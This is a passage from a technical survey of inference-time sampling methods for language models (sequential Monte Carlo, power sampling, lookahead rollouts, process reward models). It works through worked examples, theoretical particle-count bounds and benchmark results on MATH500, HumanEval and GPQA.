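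These weights contain no outside evidence of correctness. In the A/B example, squaring the probabilities of the openings raises A's share from 80% to 94%, although A usually leads to a wrong answer. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts can have the opposite effect. If A leads to 100 equally likely endings and B to two, B's share rises from 20% to 76%, because each text that begins with B is much more probable than each text that begins with A. Confidence is a useful guide when correct solutions are concentrated in a few likely texts and mistakes are scattered. If the model makes the same mistake almost every time, resampling on confidence produces more copies of that mistake.

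## Lookahead by sampled continuations

Another way to estimate a prefix's future reward is to let the base model finish it a few times and average the rewards. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines such rollouts with sequential Monte Carlo. The method needs no new value network, but it needs a reward, which on mathematics comes from an existing PRM. The LinkedIn group reported in April 2026 that the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HumanEval from 32.9% to 87.8%.

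### Prefix-only and lookahead targets

Like Puri and colleagues' particle filter, the method multiplies in a reward at every step. With $\psi_t$ as the reward for the prefix at step $t$, the final target is

$$\pi(x_{1:T}) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} m(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t}),$$

where $m$ is the base model's probability or a sharpened version of it. When $m = p$ and every reward except the last is 1, this is the tilted target.

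A prefix-only intermediate target multiplies the factors up to step $t$ and stops there. A lookahead target multiplies that product by a term for everything that could follow:

$$L_t(x_{1:t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1:T}}\ \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} m(x_s\mid x_{1:s-1})\,\psi_s(x_{1:s}).$$

When $m = p$, this term is the expected product of future rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, the term equals the prefix value, which a twist function is trained to approximate.

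When the proposal is $m$ itself, a particle's weight is $\psi_t$ under the prefix-only target and $\psi_t L_t/L_{t-1}$ under the lookahead target. The lookahead term is 1 for a finished text, so both versions have the same final target and differ only in which particles survive until then. In the A/B example, the first unit has no reward of its own, so prefix-only weights are equal after it and resampling cannot favour B.

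### What two rollouts are worth

To estimate $L_t$, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues sample $J$ continuations from $m$ and average the product of their rewards:

$$\hat L_t(x_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ \prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\psi_s\big(x_{1:t},\,x^{(j)}_{t+1:s}\big).$$

The estimate is right on average for any $J$, but it can be very noisy when $J$ is small.

Their main theorem compares the weight of a prefix with the weight $W_T$ that the finished text will have. If $W_t$ is the prefix-only weight, its expected squared error is

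$$\mathbb{E}\big[(W_T-W_t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(W_T\mid x_{1:t})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[W_t^2\,(L_t-1)^2\big].$$

The first term comes from randomness in the rest of the text, which no score at step $t$ can remove. The second comes from ignoring the future. Exact lookahead eliminates the second term, while $J$ rollouts replace it with sampling noise that shrinks like $1/J$.

In the A/B example, the finished weight is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the errors after the first unit are as follows.

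| Weight after the first unit | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Prefix-only (1 for both openings) | 0.80 |
| Average of two rollouts | 0.18 |
| Exact lookahead | 0.12 |
| The constant 0.2 for both openings | 0.16 |

The theorem exaggerates the harm of ignoring the future. Resampling depends only on relative weights, so weighting both openings 0.2 has the same effect as weighting both 1. Yet switching from 1 to 0.2 lowers the error from 0.80 to 0.16, slightly below the error with two rollouts.

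Noisy estimates can still help with resampling. With four particles and two rollouts each, sequential Monte Carlo produces a correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% with exact values and 59% without lookahead. (This assumes that the decoder keeps all four particles if every estimate is zero.) But the eight rollouts double the generated text from eight units to sixteen. Sixteen units would be enough for eight complete drafts, at least one of which would be correct 83% of the time. When an exact checker is available, rollouts are therefore worthwhile only if they work better than writing more answers with the same amount of text.

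### Power sampling and the Metropolis–Hastings step

The algorithm's correction step comes from power sampling, which uses no external reward. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample from the power distribution, which is proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$. Wang and colleagues' parallel sampler targets the same distribution.

Low-temperature sampling looks similar to sampling from the power distribution, but it raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales after every token. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token texts. One text starts with *a* and has probability 0.40, and two start with *b* and have probability 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.9 instead of 1, but the error does not affect the comparison.) With α = 2, *a* is the more likely first token under the power distribution, because 0.40² = 0.16 is more than 0.25² + 0.25² =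 0.125. Under low-temperature sampling, *b* is more likely, because the method squares the total probability of each first token, and 0.50² = 0.25 is more than 0.40² = 0.16.

To sample from the power distribution, they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from the 1950s. It starts from a finished draft $x$, proposes a changed version $x'$, and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x'\mid x)}\right),$$

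where $q$ gives the probability of proposing each change. Otherwise it keeps the old draft. The target's normalising constant cancels, so the algorithm never has to compute it.

Suppose the target is 40% A and 60% B, and the base model proposes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A move from A to B has a ratio of 6, so the algorithm always accepts it. A move from B to A has a ratio of 1/6. In a population that already matches the target, 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of drafts move from A to B and 0.6 × 0.8 × 1/6 = 8% move back, so the shares do not change.

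Karan and Du's sampler generates text in blocks of 192 tokens. Ten times after each block, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there, and accepts or rejects the result. On MATH500, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, but low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%. The sampler generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) extends it by comparing several rewrites at each step instead of one.

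Two faster methods differ in whether they look ahead. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are the low-temperature ones multiplied by a factor for each token. That factor is the lookahead term with all rewards set to 1. The method estimates it from rollouts for the most likely tokens and corrects part of the bias from dividing one estimate by another. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo with the prefix-only target $p(x_{1:t})^\alpha$ and no rollouts. It proves that, among proposals that look only at the text so far, a temperature of 1/α minimizes the variance of each step's weight.

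### One round of the algorithm

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues define two final targets. Target I multiplies the rewards by the low-temperature token probabilities, and Target II multiplies them by $p(x)^\alpha$. Their algorithm uses both, with α = 4 and 16 particles.

1. Extend. Each particle receives a new block, drawn from the base model at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Weight. The program multiplies the particle's weight by the rewards for the new block. This is the prefix-only weight for Target I.
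3. Resample, if the effective sample size is below a threshold.
4. Correct. Among the duplicates this creates, the program selects those with low rewards. It redraws the last block of each one, runs two rollouts from the old version and two from the new one, and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule for Target II. It makes two such attempts per selected particle.

The acceptance probability in the last operation is

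$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\hat L(x')}{\hat L(x)}\cdot\frac{\Psi(x')}{\Psi(x)}\cdot\frac{C(x')}{C(x)}\right),$$

where $\Psi$ is the product of the rewards in the last block. $C$ multiplies $\sum_v p(v\mid x_{1:t-1})^\alpha$ over the positions in that block, so it is larger when the model was more certain of its next tokens. A redrawn block therefore tends to replace the old one if it has higher rewards, more confident predictions or better rollouts. Two attempts cost two new blocks and eight rollouts per selected particle. This is why the program corrects only some of the population.

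### Mixed targets and lost guarantees

Without the correction, the algorithm would be ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, which converges to Target I as the number of particles grows. Applying a Metropolis–Hastings step with exact lookahead values to every particle would preserve the corresponding intermediate version of Target II. Combining the two methods preserves neither target, and no later weight compensates for the switch between targets. The theorem on squared error does not cover the combination because the algorithm leaves the lookahead term out of its weights.

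Correcting only low-reward particles also moves the population away from the target distribution. Suppose a population already has the right shares, 40% A and 60% B, and the program corrects only the A particles, which have low reward. Each attempt turns a fifth of the remaining A particles into B, and no B particle changes back, so after two attempts A's share has fallen to about 26%. A user who only wants correct answers would welcome this, but the algorithm is then a search heuristic rather than a sampler from a known distribution.

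Noise in the rollouts causes a smaller error in the A/B example. If the program corrected every particle many times using two new rollouts per version, B's share would settle at 57% instead of 60%. (This assumes that it keeps the old unit when both estimates are zero.)

The noise is much worse under Target II, where each rollout is also weighted in proportion to a power of its own probability. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) points out that such an average depends almost entirely on its most likely rollout. Suppose two rollouts from the base model have log-probabilities that differ by 10, which is a small gap for texts of several hundred tokens. With α = 4, the likelier rollout counts about ten trillion (e³⁰) times as much. Raising a rollout's reward from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies its contribution by only nine.

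Markovic-Voronov and colleagues draw rollouts at a low temperature and divide by the resulting probabilities, which changes the size of this effect but does not remove it. They use a temperature of 0.1 for HumanEval. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sampling at that temperature picks the first 98% of the time, so the two rollouts are often nearly identical. The rollouts also stop after a fixed number of blocks, so they may miss a later reward.

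### Results with three 7-billion-parameter models

The experiments cover MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, each block has 512 tokens and a PRM supplies the rewards. For HumanEval, each block has 64 tokens, and the reward combines unit test results with a smaller reward for valid syntax. In these experiments, GRPO training, which changes the model's weights by reinforcement learning, used only MATH problems.

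| MATH500 / HumanEval / GPQA, % | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 / 32.9 / 27.8 | 49.6 / 32.9 / 27.8 | 36.2 / 41.5 / 33.3 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 / 52.4 / 30.3 | 69.0 / 51.2 / 35.3 | 36.6 / 42.7 / 43.0 |
| Best-of-N | 65.0 / 60.9 / 28.2 | 68.4 / 51.2 / 34.3 | 42.0 / 43.3 / 33.8 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 70.8 / 75.6 / 34.9 | 75.8 / 60.4 / 40.9 | 46.4 / 48.7 / 36.4 |
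| Prefix-only, with rewards | 71.0 / 78.7 / 32.3 | 75.6 / 75.0 / 38.4 | 51.6 / 62.8 / 38.8 |
| Full method | 79.0 / 87.8 / 38.4 | 78.2 / 85.4 / 42.4 | 60.4 / 78.1 / 42.4 |
| GRPO | 74.0 / 56.1 / 35.4 | 78.5 / 53.7 / 39.9 | 49.2 / 52.4 / 33.3 |

The full method beat the prefix-only version in all nine comparisons. In the three HumanEval comparisons, it solved 15, 17 and 25 more of the 164 problems. GRPO beat the full method by 0.3 points on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and low-temperature sampling beat it by 0.6 points on GPQA with DeepSeek, but each gap is only one or two questions. The abstract gives the MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-7B as 78.4% instead of 79.0%, a difference of three problems.

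Markovic-Voronov and colleagues attribute the improvement over the prefix-only version to lookahead, but that version also lacks the correction step. Redrawing the last block of a bad duplicate could help even if the method scored the new block only by its immediate reward. Their appendix derives this kind of Metropolis–Hastings step, which would make a good control, but the experiments do not include it. Both versions also use the same number of particles in the comparison, so the full method generates more text.

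MATH500 solutions are short, which leaves little for lookahead to sample. Karan and Du measured an average length of about 600 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is only two blocks here. Lookahead has a clearer purpose on HumanEval, where a half-written function will usually fail every test. A reward based only on the prefix can do little beyond checking syntax, while a rollout may finish the function so the tests can run.

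### The unit tests and the token budget

HumanEval grades each program with an average of 7.7 unit tests. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues grade with these official tests but do not state whether the reward also runs them. If it does, the decoder searches using the same tests that determine its score, and the score is closer to the chance that one of many attempts succeeds than to the accuracy of a single attempt. If the reward runs only examples from the problem description, a user could do the same. Even then, the power-sampling methods and GRPO run no tests while they generate an answer, so the comparison with them is uneven.

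The 54.9-point gain over the base model also depends on an unusually low starting score. That score comes from Karan and Du, whose results list identical base scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both HumanEval and GPQA, perhaps because of a copying error. On HumanEval, Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B with standard decoding and 78.1% with Power-SMC, whereas Markovic-Voronov and colleagues list 32.9% and 68.3%. Compared with Azizi and colleagues' scores, the full method gains about 24 points over the base model and 10 over Power-SMC.

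Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested whether the gains come from extra computation by varying the number of particles from 2 to 128 on 82 HumanEval problems. Best-of-N and prefix-only sequential Monte Carlo both levelled off at about 73%. The full method kept improving and reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem.

The curve shows that adding particles to the prefix-only method is not enough. The comparison with best-of-N is unfair, though, because best-of-N chose the program with the highest probability under the base model and ignored the tests. At 300 tokens per program, 144,000 tokens is enough for 480 attempts. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, at least one of the 480 programs would be correct 99% of the time, and ranking them by test results could find it. The algorithm also discards rollouts that pass every test and uses only their scores, even though those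 rollouts are finished solutions.

The prefix-only method's plateau is some evidence that its reward does not run the grading tests. If the reward ran them and the method returned a particle that passed, using more particles should produce more correct solutions. However, particles drawn at a low temperature may be too similar for extra ones to help. The result also depends on how one answer is picked from the weighted particles, which Markovic-Voronov and colleagues do not describe.

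### Rollouts without a reward

*The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tests rollouts more cleanly. Its method, APPS, uses sequential Monte Carlo to sample from the power distribution with up to 32 particles and no reward model. When it resamples, it runs two short rollouts from selected particles and adjusts their weights by the estimated lookahead term. A second version replaces the rollouts with a small network trained to predict their effect. The two versions are otherwise the same, so the next table isolates the effect of lookahead.

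| MATH500 / HumanEval / GPQA, % | No lookahead | Two rollouts | Learned lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.4 / 62.2 / 32.3 | 78.2 / 61.6 / 42.9 | 76.4 / 64.0 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 / 56.1 / 35.4 | 73.6 / 61.0 / 37.9 | 73.4 / 62.8 / 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 45.4 / 51.2 / 33.3 | 46.2 / 51.2 / 32.3 | 45.6 / 53.7 / 32.3 |

Rollouts raised accuracy in six of the nine comparisons, made no difference in one and slightly lowered it in two. Most changes were small, with the exception of a 10.6-point gain on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each result comes from a single run.

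On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, APPS matched the 78.2% reported by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues without using a PRM, although it allowed twice as many particles. With DeepSeek, APPS reached only 46.2%, compared with 60.4% for their PRM-based method. An outside reward seems to matter more when the base model's probabilities are a poor guide to correctness.

Talwar and colleagues question whether power sampling works by approximating its target distribution. In an October 2026 test, they ran 16 low-temperature samples in parallel, and every 64 tokens they kept the four most probable prefixes and copied them to return to 16. This is essentially beam search on likelihood. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 70.0% on MATH500, close to Power-SMC's 70.6% and above the 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, however, it scored 29.7%, lower than both Power-SMC (31.9%) and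 low-temperature sampling (31.4%).

Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to match the power distribution directly gave the best accuracy on both benchmarks. With the base version, training collapsed towards very short answers, because a shorter text contains fewer uncertain tokens and so tends to have a higher total probability. Approximate samplers may avoid this problem because they do not reach the power distribution.

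The gains may not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reran Karan and Du's sampler on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy rose from 9.58% with standard sampling to 13.75% on the 2025 contest, but was exactly 10% with either method on the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

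## How many particles an imperfect scorer needs

Rollouts are meant to reduce the error in the scores. A user can also keep a flawed scorer and add particles, because sequential Monte Carlo approaches the tilted target as the population grows, even if the intermediate scores are poor. In March 2026, Golowich and colleagues proved a bound on the number of particles needed, in terms of the number of steps, the action-level coverage and the scorer's error.

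### Coverage and divergence

Action-level coverage compares the target's next-unit probabilities with the base model's:

$$C = \max \frac{\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})} = \max \frac{V^*(x_{1:t})}{V^*(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

The maximum is taken over every prefix and every next unit the base model could write. In the earlier example, the base model gets each unit of a 20-unit answer right half the time. Each right unit doubles the prefix value, so the coverage is 2. If every correct answer instead needs an opening that the base model writes once in 1,000 drafts, the coverage is at least 1,000, and a small population will usually not contain that opening.

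To measure the scorer's error, Golowich and colleagues compare the target's distribution over prefixes of length $t$, $\pi^*_t \propto p\,V^*$, with the algorithm's intermediate target, $\hat\pi_t \propto p\,\hat V$. The chi-square divergence between them is

$$D_t = \sum_{x_{1:t}} \frac{\pi^*_t(x_{1:t})^2}{\hat\pi_t(x_{1:t})} - 1.$$

It is zero when the two agree, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. It is largest when the scorer gives very low scores to prefixes that are likely under the target. For the scorer that prefers A in the A/B example, it is 2.4 after the first unit.

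*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* relates such divergences to effective sample size. If a program draws particles from one distribution and weights them to represent another, the effective sample size tends to a fraction $1/(1+D)$ of the population, where $D$ is the divergence between the two distributions. A divergence of 1 therefore leaves half of the particles effective, and 2.4 leaves 29%.

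### The bound and its proof

Let $\mu_N$ be the distribution of the text that sequential Monte Carlo returns with N particles, over many runs. For texts of T units, the main theorem is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu_N,\pi^*) \le \sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(T+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{D_t}\right),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.

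The proof uses $\hat Z$, the algorithm's estimate of the normalising constant $Z$. Weighting each run by its $\hat Z$ makes the returned texts follow the target distribution exactly. If $\hat Z$ were the same in every run, the weights would have no effect, so the unweighted output would also be exact. The error therefore comes only from variation in $\hat Z$, and the total variation distance between the unweighted output and the target is at most the average of $|\hat Z - Z|$ divided by $2Z$.

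The proof bounds that variation by tracking the expected final value of $\hat Z$ given the current particles. This expectation starts at $Z$ and ends at $\hat Z$. Each step moves it randomly, with no tendency up or down, because the N particles are only a random sample of the possible extensions. The typical move shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. It is larger when one unit can change the prefix value a lot, and when a few underrated particles hold much of the true value. Coverage accounts for the first effect and the divergence for the second. Adding up the T moves gives the bound.

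Most earlier analyses, including Zhu and Lu's, require every score to be within a constant factor of the true prefix value. The new bound holds if scores are accurate on average over the prefixes that occur under the target, so a scorer can be badly wrong about a prefix that rarely occurs.

Rare cases can dominate even an average. Suppose there are 20 steps with a coverage of 2, and the scores are exact except that, at each step, prefixes with 0.1% of the target's probability get a millionth of their proper share. The divergence is then about 1,000, and the theorem requires 77 million particles for an error of 0.1. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a second version, which adds the probability of such prefixes to the error. In this example, they add 0.019 in total, and about 120,000 particles keep the whole error at 0.1. Using more particles does not reduce the 0.019 in this version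 of the bound.

The proof also suggests changing the algorithm so that, after each run, it returns its text with probability proportional to $\hat Z$ and otherwise starts again. This applies the reweighting that would make the output exact, except that the probability is capped. The error then falls exponentially as N grows instead of like $1/\sqrt N$, but the guarantee again requires the score for every prefix to be within a known factor of its true value.

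### Applying the bound to small populations

Now suppose there are 20 steps, the coverage is 2, and the divergence is 1 at every step before the last. The bracket in the main theorem comes to 39, so an error of 0.1 requires

$$N = \frac{2 \times 39^2}{0.1^2} = 304{,}200$$

particles. Systems in practice use 16 to 64. With 32 particles the formula gives 9.75, which is no information, since a total variation distance never exceeds 1. The bound drops below 1 only above 3,042 particles. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the requirement.

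Some of this figure comes from loose steps in the algebra. Keeping a factor of one half that the final statement drops, and using a slightly sharper expression for the divergence, lowers it to about 39,000, which is still hundreds of times more particles than anyone runs.

The theorem covers the worst case, and a particular problem can be much easier. In the earlier example, the base model gets each of 20 units right half the time, and an exact scorer gives zero to any prefix containing a wrong unit. The theorem requires 80,000 particles for an error of 0.1, but eight are enough. At each step, at least one of the eight draws a right unit with probability 255/256, so the population survives all 20 steps 92% of the time.

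### Plain resampling with a perfect scorer

The standard algorithm needs more particles for longer texts, even when every score is exact. The proof uses texts made of zeros and ones. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each position, and every 1 doubles the reward, so each digit of a text drawn from the target distribution is 1 with probability 2/3.

With two particles, both draw the same digit half the time. Resampling then has no effect, and the digit is a 1 with probability 1/2. When the two differ, resampling picks the 1 with probability 2/3. Overall, a 1 appears 58% of the time instead of 67%. With 32 particles the figure is 66.2%, less than half a percentage point short.

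The shortfall is in the same direction at every step, so it adds up. With 32 particles, the total variation distance is about 0.02 over 20 digits and about 0.38 over 10,000. The expected number of 1s falls short by an amount proportional to $T/N$, while the natural spread in that number grows only like $\sqrt T$, so $N$ must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ to keep the error small. The main theorem guarantees success when $N$ grows like $T^2$, and Golowich and colleagues leave open where between these two rates the true requirement lies.

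A single particle could sample this target exactly by drawing each 1 with probability 2/3. Sequential Monte Carlo does not sample it exactly because it compares each particle only with what the others drew.

### Rejection sampling inside each step

The proposed remedy, SMC-RS, replaces this comparison with a separate test for each new prefix. One step works as follows.

1. The program picks one of the N current prefixes at random, with equal probability.
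2. The base model extends it by one unit.
3. The program accepts the result with probability

$$\frac{\hat V(x_{1:t})}{\eta\,\hat V(x_{1:t-1})},$$

where $\eta$ is at least as large as the biggest jump in score that one unit can cause.

4. It repeats these operations until it has accepted N new prefixes.

In the example with digits, the program always accepts a 1 and accepts a 0 half the time, so two thirds of accepted digits are 1s for any N. In general, the next unit follows the distribution proportional to $p\,\hat V$, regardless of the other particles. The bound becomes

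$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu_N,\pi^*) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{D_t}.$$

The requirement no longer includes the term T, so accurate scores reduce it to one particle. The next table gives the number of particles each theorem requires for an error of 0.1, again with 20 steps and a coverage of 2.

| Divergence at each step before the last | Sequential Monte Carlo | SMC-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 1 |
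| 0.01 | 95,900 | 361 |
| 1 | 304,200 | 36,100 |

Rejected units still take time to generate and score, and the expected running time grows in proportion to $\eta$. This could be a serious problem with a real PRM. If one unit can raise the score from 0.02 to 0.9, $\eta$ must be at least 45, and a unit that leaves the score unchanged is accepted on average at most once in 45 attempts. If each unit is a block of 64 tokens, most of the computation would go into discarded text.

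Other methods approximate the same improved proposal while discarding less. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu and Abdulsamad, 2026) does this for diffusion language models by giving each particle its own small particle filter, which searches for a good next move.

### The limit on methods without lookahead

SMC-RS still needs many particles when the scorer is wrong, and Golowich and colleagues prove that some dependence on length is unavoidable for a broad class of methods they call myopic. A myopic method keeps at most N prefixes at each step, each extending one it kept at the previous step, and chooses them without using scores from later steps. The proof holds even if the method has unlimited computation and can use the score of every possible prefix of the current length.

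The simplest case has one particle and a hidden string of zeros and ones. Under the target, each digit matches the hidden string 60% of the time. The scorer reveals each hidden digit one step late, after the method has chosen its own, so with one particle every choice is a guess. Over 1,000 digits, the method matches about 500 and the target about 600, even though no score is more than 25% too high or 17% too low.

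Two particles could carry both values of a digit until the hint arrives. The construction therefore delays the hint for one digit over a long stretch and fills that stretch with the one-particle problem. A method that keeps both values has only one particle for each and fails inside the stretch, while a method that keeps one value has to guess the digit. Repeating the construction defeats three particles, then four, and so on.

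Any myopic method with fewer than about $\log T/(4\log\log T)$ particles can miss most of the target, even if the coverage is 2 and every score is within a factor of 20 of its true value. The construction behind this result needs texts of length $N^{4N}$, which is 4.3 billion units for four particles, so it does not directly limit any practical system. The weakness it relies on is more realistic, because a PRM may well detect a wrong turn only after the next step has made it obvious.

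In the one-particle case, reading the scores one unit ahead would reveal each hidden digit in time. Rollouts can supply this kind of information. Nguyen and colleagues train a small network to replace rollouts, but its only input is the base model's internal state at the end of the prefix. A method that uses this network is still myopic and can benefit only from more accurate scores.

A sampler can also get around the limit by going back and rewriting. VGB, a sampler that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, does this with a series of random moves, guided by estimates of the prefix value, that either add a unit or delete the latest one. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) extends backtracking to images and robot trajectories by adding noise back to a partly finished result and removing it again. On problems with a known target, this sampler recovered the right distribution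 despite faulty intermediate scores, while the other guided samplers tested did not.

### A test with a known target

Testing the theory on a language model requires a target that researchers can sample directly. Golowich and colleagues get one by using the same model with two prompts. The base distribution is the model's output distribution under one prompt, and the target is its output distribution under the other. The reward of a text is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt. The exact value of a prefix is the same ratio for the prefix, so computing it takes only two passes of the model.

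Both main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B and 32 particles. To vary coverage, the researchers kept the scores exact and changed the target prompt, generating texts of 32 tokens. The base prompt asked for a short story, and 50 target prompts asked for the story in different styles, such as a news article. The true coverage over a whole vocabulary is enormous and practically impossible to compute, so they used the KL divergence per token between target and base, which averages the logarithm of the same factor. Sampling error rose clearly with this divergence, both here and in four further sets of prompts.

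To vary the scorer's accuracy, they made the base and target prompts identical and used texts of 64 tokens. Every exact prefix value is then 1. The faulty scores were

$$\hat V(x_{1:t}) = \left(\frac{p_{\text{style}}(x_{1:t})}{p_{\text{story}}(x_{1:t})}\right)^{\alpha(1-t/T)},$$

which pull the early text towards another style and fade to the exact value by the last token. Without any steering, the base model would have sampled this target perfectly, so the experiment measures the damage that a misleading scorer does. With $\alpha = 2$, the correlation between sampling error and the KL divergence from the target to the scorer's distribution halfway through was 0.81 over the 50 scorers.

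Sampling error here is a rough measure that compares the average log-probability of each token, under both prompts, between texts from the algorithm and texts from the target. Two different distributions can have the same averages, so a low error does not prove that the sampler is accurate. Golowich and colleagues chose it partly because 32 particles are too few to bring the full distributions close together.

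Estimates of the chi-square divergence $D$ were unreliable in this setting, but they were much larger than the number of particles. Large values are expected for long prefixes because, as *Faster LLM Inference* notes, $1+D$ multiplies from token to token if tokens are independent and alike. A divergence of just 0.2 per token would then grow to about 117,000 over 64 tokens. Even so, sampling error fell steadily as the number of particles grew from 2 to 128. Coverage and scorer accuracy therefore predict which cases are harder, but the bound is far too pessimistic to predict the size of the error.

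### Higher divergence and higher accuracy on MATH500

In the MATH500 comparison, sequential Monte Carlo did better than best-of-32 on most problems. The comparison used a Qwen2.5 model with about a billion parameters and the same 7-billion-parameter PRM as Puri and colleagues, and both methods returned the finished answer with the highest score. Puri and colleagues had reported averages, which could hide many problems where resampling does harm, but there were few such problems in this comparison. Sequential Monte Carlo also did better on most AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

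The methods used the same number of samples but different amounts of computation. The program resampled after blocks of at most 64 tokens, so a 640-token solution needed at least ten rounds and 320 PRM calls, compared with 32 calls for best-of-32. The PRM is much larger than the base model, and calling it was the main bottleneck.

To see whether a more accurate scorer gives better answers, Golowich and colleagues varied how extreme the PRM's scores were on ten MATH500 problems. They multiplied its raw outputs by λ before turning them into probabilities. Setting λ = 2 squares the odds, so prefix scores of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.99 and 0.16, and their ratio grows from 3 to 6.4. For each λ, they estimated the chi-square divergence and measured how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct.

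Accuracy often rose with the divergence, although the theory predicts that it should fall. Ten problems are too few to show how common this is, but the A/B example behaves the same way. With exact values, the divergence is zero and 40% of a large population finishes correctly. Squaring the values raises the divergence to 1 and the share to 55%, and raising them to the fourth power gives a divergence of 51 and a share of 60%. The exaggerated scores remove nearly all the A particles, including the few that would have succeeded.

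Golowich and colleagues suspect the same mechanism on MATH500, where extreme scores may remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct kinds of solution, which raises the divergence sharply. Exaggerating scores helps only if the scorer already ranks prefixes correctly. Squaring the scores of the scorer that rates A higher would lower the share of correct finishes from 16% to 13%. The divergence rises in both cases, so a rise doesn't show whether the distortion is useful or harmful.

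For a right-or-wrong reward, a small sampling error guarantees high accuracy. Every text in the target distribution is correct, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most the total variation distance from the target. But an accurate program can still have a large sampling error. For example, a program that always returns the same correct proof is never wrong, but if that proof has 1% of the target's probability, the program's total variation distance from the target is 0.99.

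### Theories of finding one right answer

Golowich and colleagues propose a weaker goal than matching the target, which is to cover some part of it. A theory for this goal would need to bound the chance that at least one promising prefix survives every resampling. It would also need to account for how the program chooses its final answer, since a correct answer in the population is no use if the program returns another one.

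That last choice can cancel most of the benefit of better sampling. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) compared an eight-particle sampler with a search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate, using a diffusion language model. At least one of the eight final answers was correct on 77.9% of problems with sequential Monte Carlo and on 67.3% with the search. When the PRM picked the answer to return, accuracy was 66.3% with sequential Monte Carlo and 65.2% with the search. Choosing among eight candidates with an outcome reward model gave 75.1%, so most of the lost accuracy came from poor selection.

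Two other 2026 papers develop theories of accuracy for simpler procedures. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N through the distributions of scores for correct and incorrect answers. With many samples, the result depends on whether the highest scores belong mostly to correct or incorrect answers. The analysis uses no target distribution and assumes independent samples, whereas particles that survive resampling often share most of their text.

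*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts the attempts a model needs to write one correct solution when it can read and reflect on its earlier attempts. The theory assumes that the base model gives the right next step a probability of at least γ. If only one next step is right, the action-level coverage at that point is at most 1/γ, so this condition resembles a bound on coverage. The theory also assumes that reflection reliably identifies the earliest wrong step, instead of assuming accurate prefix values. The number of attempts then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while independent sampling needs exponentially many.

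## Tokens, blocks and reasoning steps compared

The methods so far score text after a token, a block, a reasoning step or a whole answer, and most could use a different unit. In the next table, "correction" means anything that can repair the result after the scorer misjudges a prefix.

| Method | Action unit | Scorer | Rule of selection | Correction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Whole answer | Outcome reward model | Highest score | None | N complete answers |
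| ARGS, RAD | Token | Reward model, on k likely tokens | Highest total, or a random draw that favours it | None | k reward calls per token |
| FaRMA, GenARM | Token | Network that scores the whole vocabulary | As above | None | Training, then one extra pass per token |
| Controlled decoding | Block | Trained estimate of the prefix value | Highest of K | None | Training, then K calls per block |
| CARDS | Segment of up to 32 tokens | Outcome reward model | Accept or redraw | None after acceptance | 39 reward calls and 833 base-model passes per 128-token reply |
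| AdaSearch | 32 or 64 tokens | Preference model or PRM | Highest score | None | 120 calls for four blocks |
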